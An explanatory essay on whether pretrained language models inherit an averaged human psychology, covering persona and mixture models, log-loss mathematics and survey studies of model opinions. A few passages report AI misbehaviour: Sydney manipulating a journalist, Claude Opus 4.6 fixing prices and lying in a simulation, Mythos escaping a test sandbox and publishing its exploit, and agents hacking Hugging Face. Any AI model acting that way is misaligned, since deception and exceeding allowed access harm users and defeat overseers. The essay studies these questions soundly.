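# Averaged Human Psychology as the Default of a Pretrained Text Predictor, and Whether It Would Be Benign

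## Text predictors and the idea of an averaged human mind

Averaged human psychology is a hypothesis about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models are first trained to predict text that people wrote. The hypothesis is that this training gives a model motives of its own, which are roughly the average of the writers' motives. Some who find this plausible add that the average would be safe, since most people are decent enough. Others hold that a model can reproduce human text very accurately and still work internally in a way that has little to do with how people work.

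### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they give the model the beginning of a document, have it assign probabilities to what might come next, and adjust its internal numbers so that the text that actually came next gets a higher probability. They repeat this over books, news articles, code, forum threads and much else. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

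A base model continues documents, so if it is given a list of quiz questions, it may well add more questions instead of answering them, as a University of New Mexico teaching page explains. Alexander (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells a story about a user who asked an early model a question and got a dumb answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a smart answer. The model could have produced the better answer the first time, but nothing in the text had made a smart answer the likely continuation.

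In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a base model continue a short story. In it, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job as vice-president. In the finished passage, David has been after the same job for months and gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. To continue a story like that well, a model needs some grasp of what Linda wants, what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, as well as which words go together. A persona is a character whose speech and behavior a model can continue, such as David, Barack Obama or a regular on a web forum.

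Developers can get a crude assistant out of a base model without further training by putting a few sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. A helpful reply then becomes the most likely continuation. This is called conditioning. The added text is evidence about what kind of document this is, so it narrows the range of plausible continuations. Post-training, which is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent, changes the model itself. One common method is reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that score highly. According to Marks and colleagues, the result is still a persona. They call it the Assistant and think it draws on the people and fictional characters in the pretraining data.

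David has motives in the way any character in a story does. Whether the model that writes David has any is a separate question. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to ascribe goals to the characters but risky to ascribe them to the model. Averaged human psychology is a hypothesis about what motivates the model itself, if anything does, when the text doesn't call for a particular character.

### Three claims in one

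The hypothesis and its hopeful extension come to three claims:

1. A predictor acquires human-like motives by default, just from learning to predict what people write.
2. Those motives are an average over the writers.
3. A system moved by that average would be benign, meaning that it would not be disposed to cause serious harm in the role it has.

Three separate claims are easy to conflate: that a text predictor has human motives, that its mind is an average of many people's, and that such a mind would be safe. A model might have thoroughly human motives but keep many distinct characters separate, like portraits in an album, rather than blend them into one, like a composite photograph. Even if the model does average them, the result might be unsafe, because a mind that makes a pleasant conversation partner may not be one to trust with power that nobody can check. The claim about safety is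 also conditional. It could be true of an averaged human mind even if no language model ever has one, in which case it would not apply to any existing model.

The argument that models are safe because they are averaged people requires all three claims. If someone gives the first claim a 75% chance of being true, and gives each later claim the same chance assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 42% chance of being sound. Models might still be safe for reasons unrelated to resembling people, so the remaining 58% is not the probability of disaster.

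### The faithful but alien predictor

The best-known statement of the rival view is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one, so it would be surprising if a system trained on that task ended up thinking the way humans do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the point in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI can be great at imitating humans without being human-like.

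*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) describes a thought experiment in which aliens train a model like today's on their own civilisation's internet. The model might come to think like the aliens. But it might also predict their text with much the same mechanisms that today's models use for human text, in which case a model would resemble its writers only in its output.

None of this settles how a model works inside. Alexander makes the point in a later post, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, and a monk can use his evolved brain to swear an oath of celibacy. What a training process rewards and what happens inside the thing it produces are different levels of description. Alexander is answering people who dismiss AI as "just"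 predicting the next word, but his argument also applies to both positions here, because neither "it learned from people, so it is like people" nor "it learned to predict, so it is alien" follows from the training alone.

### Alien does not mean dangerous

Whether a system resembles people is a separate question from whether it is safe, so there are four possible combinations. Each has examples, though some are more speculative than others.

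A system can be both human-like and benign, and the ordinary helpful assistant is the obvious candidate. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, which found that models represent the Assistant persona internally as close to helpful, professional types of human. If that likeness extends to motives, an assistant that declines to help with a crime may do so for reasons similar to a decent consultant's.

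A text predictor can also be human-like and dangerous. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, picked fights with users, showed jealousy and spite, and tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Byrnes (2026) argues in *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* that Sydney behaved this way because it had learned only by copying text, with no reinforcement learning, and so could show any vice that people show. One commenter replied that this doesn't explain why Sydney was so much worse than other models of its time, which seems right, though imitation can still explain where the jealousy came from. Sydney did limited damage from inside a chat window, but the same temperament could be dangerous in a system in charge of anything important.

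In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) describes language models as unlike people and yet benign. He argues that they absorb human values from text but lack the drives that make humans dangerous to each other. Animals compete for resources, and natural selection gave them an urge to survive and dominate. A language model has no body to maintain, and developers select it for being useful. The danger Heylighen does see is servility, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can push a troubled user further into delusion. His argument is weaker for systems rewarded in training for getting things done in the world, because that reward is also a selection pressure, and acquiring resources often helps a system get things done.

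Alexander's early post has a more everyday example of the same combination. A person whose job was to predict the text of a manuscript in Oxford might phone the librarian and ask what was in it. The early models Alexander had in mind didn't do this, even though they could perhaps have described how to make the call. This strange way of predicting was part of what made them harmless.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an alien and dangerous system. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of the book's companion, they grant that human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model, but they deny that this helps much. They think a complicated tangle of machinery drives the model. Some of it may be loosely connected to ideas like kindness, but they argue that a superintelligence that cared about something close to kindness, rather than kindness itself, would still be a catastrophe.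 For a present-day case, Byrnes offers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Byrnes compares this sort of behaviour to a genie that grants the letter of a wish by any means available. The comparison is apt, but Byrnes blames later training in which an automatic checker determines the rewards, so the incident is weak evidence of what prediction produces by itself.

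### Where the idea came from, and who believes what

The idea has no founding paper. A precursor, *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer?*, appeared on a forum during the excitement over GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its title refers to a standard thought experiment in which an AI given the goal of making paperclips turns everything into them. The post suggested that learning from human text makes such outcomes fairly easy to avoid. In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer called Janus published an essay, "Simulators", which argued that models like GPT simulate how texts unfold and are not agents with goals, though the characters in those texts may have goals of their own. Alexander's post brought this view to a wider readership a few months later, and Yudkowsky replied in April 2023. By the end of that year, academic papers such as *Taming Simulators* (2023) were using the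 same vocabulary. Laboratory researchers were writing along similar lines. Marks and colleagues do not claim that their version is original, and they credit several authors going back to 2022.

The main positions today are these:

- Marks and colleagues hold that a predictor learns a large cast of human-like characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, but they are unsure whether anything else in the model has goals.
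- The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) makes the optimistic case that human text leaves a model with a rough sense of human norms, so that partial alignment is what one should expect by default.
- Yudkowsky and Soares think that human-like output is poor evidence of human-like motives, and that the real motives of a superintelligence would be fatal.
- Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), accepts that pure imitators are not ruthless by default, because the humans they imitate aren't, but expects superintelligence to come from goal-seeking systems that are.
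- Heylighen thinks that models have human values at second hand and no drives of their own, and so no wish to take over.
- Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI can be safe without having motives anyone would be happy to see pursued to the limit.

None of the six fully defends all three claims. The Cosmos Institute's essay comes closest, but its claim is more about norms than motives. It concedes that playing a saint and a villain equally well does not make an actor a saint, and says that models inherit "all of us", which includes the worst of us.

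### Why it matters now that models act

A mistaken theory of a model's motives had fairly minor consequences when the model only wrote text for people to read. By 2026 developers were running the same kind of model as an agent, whose output may be a command that a computer executes. In one simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was assigned to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. In April 2026 Anthropic described a more capable model, Mythos, which in testing had broken out of a restricted environment, gained wider internet access and posted details of the exploit on obscure public websites.

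How to respond to such behaviour depends on what one thinks causes it. The Cosmos Institute sees Mythos as something like a desperate professional taking shortcuts, and recommends the remedies one would use for an overworked employee, such as clearer instructions, closer review and better incentives. That advice is sensible if the resemblance is real, but if the system is more like Byrnes's genie, closer review may mostly teach it what reviewers miss.

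The same uncertainty affects how developers inspect and train their models. Marks and colleagues point out that if the Assistant persona explains everything an AI assistant does, then making the assistant safe only requires giving that character safe intentions. Auditors could then look inside the model for familiar traits like resentment or paranoia, and developers could improve the character by adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. Tice and others found in 2026 that extra descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pretraining data led to better-behaved assistants, which is some evidence that adding such stories works. But if part of the model has goals that belong to no persona, an audit of the Assistant could miss them.

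Developers are also moving away from pure prediction. In the comments on the loss-functions post, Byrnes says models learned mostly by imitation until about mid-2024, and companies then added more and more of other kinds of training because imitation alone was not making the models capable enough. Any motives a model gets from prediction are therefore only a starting point, and nobody knows how long they last under this further training. Marks and colleagues say their account did not seem to predict behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they find it plausible that it will become much less useful in future.

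## An average person, a mixture of people and a typical person

Whether a text predictor averages its writers depends on what averaging means. Suppose a model trains on first-person accounts by people who got too much change from a cashier. There are two types of writer, where a type is whatever stays fixed about a writer from one occasion to the next. Mostly honest people make up 80% of the writers and return the extra money 90% of the time. The other 20% return it only 10% of the time.

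A model of these writers could resemble any of the following:

- An averaged person is one character whose disposition is the weighted mean of everybody's. Here that is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so this character returns the money 74% of the time on every occasion, whatever happened on the last one.
- A mixture is a probability distribution over the types, each with its own disposition intact. It starts with an 80% chance that the writer is mostly honest and a 20% chance that the writer is mostly dishonest.
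- A typical person is the most common type, who returns the money 90% of the time.

No writer in the example is the averaged person, because none returns the money close to 74% of the time. People easily confuse the averaged person with the mixture because both give the same first prediction, and their predictions don't differ until the second occasion.

### What log loss rewards

The penalty that pretraining minimises is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) A model that gave the right token a 50% chance pays 0.69, and one that gave it 1% pays 4.6. If p(x) is the true probability of each possible next token and q(x) is the model's, the average penalty over many cases is

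−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the text, is the part of the penalty that comes from the text being unpredictable, and no model can reduce it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. So only a model that gives the true probabilities gets the lowest possible penalty.

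Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain that the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A model that gets every next-token probability right therefore also gets the probability of every document right.

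Squared loss on a single number gives a very different answer. Suppose half of people give 0 to some cause and half give 100, and a model has to name one figure. Predicting 50 has a loss of 2,500 every time, while predicting 0 has a loss of 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, which averages 5,000. The best answer is therefore 50, an amount that nobody gives. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the best single forecast is always the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. A model trained with log loss instead puts half its probability on 0 and half on 100, for a loss of 0.69. If it put everything on 50, its loss would be infinite, because it would have given the true amount zero probability.

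The mean appears because a model has to answer with one number, not because the errors are squared. The Brier score also squares errors, but they are errors in the probabilities. Shao and colleagues show that it is strictly proper too, and they trained language models with it successfully. When a model has to give a probability for every possible answer, training doesn't push it to merge 0 and 100 into 50.

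For a collection of text by many kinds of writer, the true distribution has a particular form:

p(next | context) = Σ p(type | context) · p(next | type, context)

The sum runs over types of writer. For each type, the first factor is the chance that this type of writer produced the text so far, and the second is how likely such a writer is to write what comes next. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same formula as an integral over authors' hidden states, including their emotions, beliefs and goals, and therefore call base models "Persona Mixture Models".

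The formula is the ordinary rule for adding up probabilities over cases. It would hold for a perfect predictor even if nothing inside the network corresponded to a type of person, so it doesn't show how a model arrives at its predictions. It also describes the writers in the training data, who may differ from people at large. Real models only approximate a perfect predictor, and the formula doesn't show how closely.

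### Evidence that models keep their writers apart

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote eight candidate replies in place of a human speaker, in conversations from five collections. For three of the collections, they scored how closely the whole set of replies matched the replies people had written, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The instruction-trained versions scored substantially lower, and their eight replies to the same conversation were much more alike.

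That is good evidence against describing base models as a typical person, since a model that wrote only the most common kind of reply would miss most of what people say. It is weaker evidence against the averaged person, because single replies can occur in the right proportions even if none of them comes from a consistent speaker, just as both models of the change example start at 74%. Telling a mixture from an average requires looking at several choices within one document.

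In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles from a toy encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author and listed ten propositions, but the articles didn't identify their authors. Of the new articles the trained network generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A blended author would have mixed the two sets in nearly every article. Andreas could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles of the first type, it generated articles of that type 89% of the time.

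Product reviews make a more natural test, because an averaged reviewer would be lukewarm about everything. Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and others, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The unit predicted whether a rating was favourable with 92% accuracy, though the network was trained without ratings. Forcing the unit high or low made the network generate praise or complaints. Nothing in either experiment looks like a blend, though the models are small and old, and Andreas says that real models infer the author less cleanly than the toy did.

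### How evidence about the writer changes the prediction

In the change example, the mixture starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the writer is mostly honest. Suppose the account begins with the writer keeping the extra money. Mostly dishonest people do that 90% of the time and mostly honest people 10% of the time, so a dishonest writer is nine times as likely to do it. The odds become 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance that the writer is mostly honest. The predicted probability that the writer acts honestly next time is then 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 0.35. A second dishonest act changes the odds by another factor of nine, to 4 to 81, and lowers the prediction to about 0.14.

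| Chance of returning the money next time | No evidence | After one dishonest act | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged person | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mixture | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Typical person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An honest act moves the mixture the other way, to 0.88. This shift is smaller than the one after a dishonest act because the model already assigned honesty a higher probability.

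Training favours this behaviour because it lowers loss. On the first occasion, the averaged person and the mixture have the same log loss. On the second, the mixture's expected loss is about 23% lower, because it uses the first act to infer who is writing. Documents usually contain far more clues than one act, so a model that ignored them would be much less accurate.

Real models appear to update in roughly this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a 2025 paper, offers one description of how a model's odds of adopting a persona change as examples of that persona's answers accumulate. In its account, later examples count for less than they would for an ideal reasoner, so the first few have too much relative influence. If two dishonest acts counted as only one and a half, for instance, the prediction in the change example would move in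 the same direction but stop at 0.20 instead of 0.14.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) expresses the internal state of an instruction-trained model as a weighted blend of three states, each typical of one persona, and interprets the weights as the model's belief about which persona is speaking. As the model read more first-person statements from one persona, that persona's weight approached 1, ending at an average of 0.96. The researchers used only three personas, which they chose in advance, so this is far from a map of everyone a model can imitate. But it illustrates how blending and separation can coexist. The possible blends form a triangle with one persona at each corner, and evidence for a persona moves the model's state from a mixture in the middle toward that persona's corner.

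### Sampling, temperature and long texts

A predictor outputs only probabilities for the next token. To generate text, software picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For an ideal mixture, documents sampled from these probabilities have the same statistics as documents each written entirely by one writer drawn from the population.

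Andreas points out, however, that the model gets information about the speaker one token at a time and does not start out committed to any set of beliefs. Suppose the text so far is "The best evidence that rutabagas are", and the next word is "sentient". Few people believe that rutabagas are sentient, but a good predictor now has to continue as one of those few would, because otherwise the document would make no sense. An unlikely word early in a text can therefore determine whose beliefs the rest of it expresses.

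The difference between a mixture and an averaged person grows large over a long text. In an account of ten occasions, the averaged person keeps the money all ten times with a probability of 0.26 to the tenth power, or about one in 700,000. The mixture's probability is about 7%, or one in fourteen, because a fifth of its writers are mostly dishonest and stay that way from one occasion to the next. The mixture's writers are also more likely to return the money all ten times, doing so in 28% of accounts, compared with about 5% for the averaged person.

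Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, a 74% chance of returning the money becomes 89%. As T approaches zero, the software always takes the most likely option, and the mixture starts to look like an exaggerated typical person who returns the money every time.

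In a neutral context, setting the temperature near zero is an easy way to remove the dishonest minority, and the character never steals. But low temperature amplifies whatever the context favours. If the text already contains one dishonest act, the chance of honesty is 0.35, so at a temperature near zero the character keeps the money, both this time and on every later occasion.

Base models can also fall short of the ideal by losing track of a simulated person's intentions over a long conversation, as Kang and colleagues report. They distinguish this from differences between runs that are not errors but result from a vague prompt. A prompt that gives only an age and an occupation fits many people, so two runs may produce people with quite different views. To continue with the same person, the experimenter has to put the new details about that person into the text.

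### When blending does happen

So far the averaged person has done badly, but there are conditions under which a predictor really does blend people.

When the text gives little evidence about who wrote it, the next-token probabilities are a weighted average of what every possible writer might say. From a single short answer, a reader can't tell a mixture of people from a blend of them. A forum post, *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, gives an example in which this averaging is useful. (The shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and in AI jokes it stands for the raw model behind a chatbot's friendly mask.) Suppose the text so far fits a scientist, a doctor or a poet equally well. On a multiple-choice question, the scientist is equally likely to pick A or B, the doctor A or C, and the poet A or D. The model then gives A a probability of one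 half and each of the other options one sixth. At low temperature it answers A, which pools the knowledge of all three, but it has not created a scientist-doctor-poet with motives of their own.

Limited capacity can also make a model predict the averaged person. If a model can store only one number for the chance that a writer returns the money, log loss favours 0.74, which is exactly the averaged person's chance. Similarly, any model that cannot tell two groups of writers apart, or gains too little from doing so, will treat them as one group. Large models can distinguish many more types than small ones, but presumably even they merge rare people about whom there is little text. The averaged person is therefore best understood as what a model predicts when it fails to distinguish people, and it should describe models less well as they improve.

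The last is that every persona runs on the same parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so what a model learns from one writer can carry over into its version of another. Kang and colleagues found that models struggle to "unknow" things when playing someone with little education, so simulated novices make fewer mistakes than real ones. They also say that personality traits are more strongly correlated in models' survey answers than in people's, which suggests that the simulated individuals are somewhat too consistent. If knowledge carries over between characters, motives might too, and that would be a kind of averaging that the mixture formula leaves out. But the findings about knowledge don't establish that this happens with motives, and how much it happens is an empirical question.

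*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises a further concern, that later training may assemble the assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than from their average or a single type. Such an assistant may value things that nobody intended. It can be as patient as one writer and as vindictive as another, whereas an average over the population would be moderately patient and hardly vindictive.

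### Why rare types matter

If a model is a mixture, its safety depends on all the characters it can produce, including the uncommon ones. Suppose that 2% of the types are malign and that each new conversation draws a type independently. The chance of at least one malign character in a hundred conversations is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The chance passes 50% at 35 conversations, and popular chatbots have millions of conversations a day.

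An averaged person with a 2% chance of acting malignly on each occasion would also have an 87% chance of at least one malign act in a hundred occasions. But the averaged person's malign acts are independent of each other, while the mixture's cluster together because a malign character stays malign. If a harmful plan needs ten malign acts in a row, and malign characters always act malignly, 2% of the mixture's characters will carry it through. The averaged person will do so about once in 10^17 attempts. The averaged person is therefore preferable, but assuming that a predictor behaves like one could lead us to underestimate the risk of such plans.

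The 87% figure is not an estimate for any actual system. The 2% share is an assumption, later training changes it, and the draws are not independent when many conversations start from the same instructions. A hundred actions within one conversation are also closer to one draw than to a hundred. Context changes the share too. If malign writers are ten times as likely as others to have written a certain kind of passage, a prompt containing such a passage raises their share from 2% to about 17%. An ordinary request for a recipe might lower it to almost nothing. A low average rate of bad behaviour can therefore come from a small number of thoroughly bad characters, and a test with neutral prompts may never elicit them.

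### The averaged face

A popular analogy compares a language model's output to an averaged face, the smooth and rather pleasant image made by overlaying many portraits. In a 2023 post, Marcello attributes the comparison to a Twitter thread by the AI researcher Owain Evans and argues that the analogy fails.

Marcello objects that the training data cover very little of the space of possible conversations. Nearly every portrait has a nose in about the same place, so the nose of the averaged face stays close to real noses. Conversations have no such fixed layout. A passage of only twenty tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^94 possible forms, and any training collection contains only a minute fraction of them. Models must therefore extrapolate constantly, and their behavior in unfamiliar cases depends on which general rules they happened to learn. Marcello concludes that if models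 are like averaged faces, they are faces that fall apart into shoggoths when someone looks from an unusual angle.

The mathematics partly supports this. Log loss penalises a model only on contexts that appear in training. Two models that predict perfectly on those contexts would have the same training loss even if their predictions differed completely elsewhere. So the proof that the ideal predictor is a mixture does not apply to contexts absent from the data.

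But the count of possible passages overstates the problem. Most of those 10^94 strings are gibberish, and most sensible new sentences rearrange familiar parts. A model that has read many accounts of people returning change can probably handle a story about a cashier in a town it has never come across. The objection is stronger when the situation is new. No human writer has run as ten thousand copies at once or read a library in an afternoon, so the text contains only guesses about how a person would behave in that position. Even then, the objection shows only that the data don't determine the behavior, not that the behavior would be monstrous.

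The analogy also has a more basic fault, which affects even ordinary portraits seen from the usual angle. A model trained to predict the brightness of each point in a portrait under squared loss would draw an averaged face, because the best guess at every point is the mean. A model trained with log loss instead learns the probabilities of different faces, and sampling from those gives one particular person's face.

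### Whose average, and weighted how?

Anyone who still wants to describe a model's character by averaging over all the personas it can play has to decide how much each persona counts. In the change example, counting each writer once gives 0.74, but if the dishonest fifth wrote half of the text, counting by words gives 0.50. Pretraining weights writers by the number of tokens they wrote, so prolific writers count more, and developers change the weights again when they filter out some documents and repeat others. During use, prompts determine which personas appear, so a model used mostly to write crime novels will show a different average from one used to answer tax questions.

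*Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* illustrates this point, in the discussion below the post, with a hypothetical superintelligent model. The model becomes a benevolent ruler if the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, and turns the world into paperclips if the number is odd. One can report the proportion of each outcome for a given set of prompts, but it would be strange to call that the model's true character. Motives are also harder to average than probabilities. For example, the average of two rival football fans might be someone who hopes for a draw, which neither fan wants.

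The post itself argues for "masks all the way down". It compares the search for a model's real identity to a shell game in which the swindler has already removed the ball, so it isn't under any of the shells. A model could play a shoggoth, the post argues, but that would be another mask, no more real than the friendly assistant. Janus's essay "Simulators", from the year before, reached a similar view by comparing the model to the laws of physics and its characters to the things that move according to those laws. Janus thinks crediting the predictor with its characters' goals is as mistaken as concluding, when a student fails an exam, that the laws of physics haven't learned the material.

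Janus also thinks the mixture picture understates what these models do. Most prompts that produce sensible text never occurred in the training data, and language lets a model combine familiar elements into people and situations that nobody has described before. That seems right, so the types in the formula can't just be the people who wrote the data. They must also include combinations of traits that no writer had, which makes any average over them even harder to define.

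One commenter under the shoggoth post replied that the shoggoth is the process that predicts tokens well, and was never meant to be an average over masks. The commenter imagines an agent that loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws. Someone could arrange the balls so that they simulate a would-be conqueror, or a creature that wants only a pint of chocolate ice cream. The agent would want neither conquest nor ice cream. The poster asked for evidence that any model has such a goal across all the characters it plays, and commenters replied with arguments about efficient computation but no experiment. Marks and colleagues leave the same question open, contrasting the masked shoggoth with a model that works like an operating system, running characters without any purpose of its own.

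Both sides of that exchange reject averaged human psychology. The believer in masks thinks only the characters have motives, and the believer in the shoggoth thinks any further motives would belong to the prediction machinery, which needn't resemble a person, average or otherwise. The formula does contain one average, but it is an average of next-token predictions. Each type's prediction is weighted by that type's probability given the text so far, so the weights change with every token the model reads.

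## Whose motives the text records, and how closely models match them

Pretraining text is an uneven sample of humanity. Someone who posts on a forum every day for ten years may contribute millions of words, while someone who never goes online contributes none. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom ten have written 2,000 posts each and the rest have written ten each. Those ten are 1% of the members but have written about two thirds of the posts. If quarrelsome people post more, a model trained on the forum will produce quarrelsome replies more readily than the typical member does.

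Whole countries are over- or under-represented in the same way. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. People elsewhere are less likely to be literate, to use the internet, or to produce text that AI companies can easily collect. English also makes up a much larger share of the training data than of the world's conversations.

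Some of the text doesn't express its author's motives. A crime novelist who has never hurt anyone may have written thousands of pages from the viewpoint of murderers, and pretraining uses those pages just as it uses a diary. Stories and articles about how AIs behave are similar, because nearly all of them come from people describing what they imagined, hoped or feared an AI would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built a blocklist to find such text, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. The share that is actually about AI behavior is probably lower, since a blocklist also catches documents that mention AI in passing.

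Developers then choose what to keep. Tice and colleagues used DCLM, a public collection of web text whose makers tuned it heavily to produce models that score well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Such tuning need not keep kind and spiteful writers in their original proportions. All these choices affect each type of writer's starting probability in the mixture formula, so "the average human" in a model's training data is an average over the words left after collection and filtering.

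### What people write and what moves them

Even a perfectly representative collection would record what people write, which often differs from their motives. Heylighen thinks this makes models safer. He argues that people mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so public documents seldom contain plans for murder or embezzlement and usually condemn such crimes. A model that continues these documents will therefore tend to produce acceptable text too. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model might complete with "morally wrong and unjust" but practically never with "OK". He concludes that language models give ethical answers by default.

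If a model picks up the motives people express in text, it might turn out nicer than those people, because they show their better motives in writing and leave out the worse ones. But people with bad motives also write, and they have the most reason to sound like everyone else. A model that predicts text well may learn to infer the motives they hide.

Suppose that one in ten used-car adverts hides a fault, and that every hidden fault, and nothing else, later leads to an angry review. Sellers who are hiding a fault ask for a quick sale in 60% of their adverts, and honest sellers do so in 20%. After reading a request for a quick sale, an ideal predictor raises the probability of a hidden fault from 10% to 25%. If the angry review then appears, this predictor's log loss on it is 1.39 nats, compared with 2.30 for a predictor that ignored the request and stayed at 10%. Training to reduce log loss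 therefore favours inferring a concealed motive whenever that motive affects later text. Such text includes court reports, leaked emails, memoirs, and novels whose narrator knows what the villain is thinking. Training gives a model no reason to represent a motive that never leaves a trace in the text.

Heylighen's argument seems right about what a model will usually write when nothing in the context suggests bad intentions, but it is weaker as an argument about motives. Completing his sentence correctly requires knowing a moral norm, which a con man also knows. The car example shows that a well-trained predictor should be able to continue the texts of people who sound decent but aren't, and the polite tone of most public writing doesn't guarantee otherwise. The example doesn't establish bad motives either, because working out that a seller is lying is different from wanting to lie.

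### Opinions and values

Researchers can test whom a model resembles by giving it a questionnaire that thousands of people have already answered. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by Pew Research, an American polling organisation. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of Americans who chose it, overall and in 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score is 1 when the two distributions are identical, and it falls as more answers would have to move, or move further along the scale, to make them match.

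The base models resembled one another in fitting moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics best, whereas OpenAI's post-trained models fitted liberal, wealthy and well-educated people better. This change in ranking was smaller than the general decline in fit. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 with moderates and 0.774 with liberals. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.705 with moderates and 0.721 with liberals, so it matched liberals better than moderates but matched both groups less well than davinci did. No model resembled an average American, since each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

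Later work makes the base models' results harder to interpret. Language models tend to favour certain answer labels, such as A, whatever the question. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) corrected for this by shuffling the order of the answers to questions from an American census survey. Base models of every size then chose almost evenly among the answers to every question, as if at random. A random answerer will look most like whichever group disagrees most within itself, so a good match with moderates might not be evidence of moderate views. Santurkar and colleagues also shuffled the answers and report that their findings held up, so the problem may not be equally bad for all surveys. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found another difficulty, which is that base models give far more unusable answers than post-trained models.

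By 2023 some researchers had reported that GPT-3 had an "average personality" by human standards. Atari and colleagues examined which humans GPT most resembled. They used the World Values Survey, which covers topics including religion, trust, family and politics, with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT, to imitate a national sample. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, the more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70).

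The pattern extended beyond opinions. In one task, people see three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and choose the two that belong together. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

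This is good evidence that GPT did not give the answers of an average human being. Whether pretraining was responsible is less clear. Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, but they didn't test a base model for comparison, and they point out that companies' later efforts to prevent harmful output could also make a model less like people in general. GPT's answers were also outliers on some of the main dimensions along which nations differ, so they weren't simply those of a typical Westerner.

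More recent studies suggest that models contain a good deal of information about other cultures even if their answers don't match those of people from those cultures. In *The Culture Within* (2026), pairs of countries that a model represents as similar also tended to have similar survey answers, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.52 in three models, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance alone. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) follows one base model through three stages of post-training, prompting it at each stage to answer as people from twelve countries, and reports that post-training erases the differences between cultures in its answers.

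### Matching the mean and matching the spread

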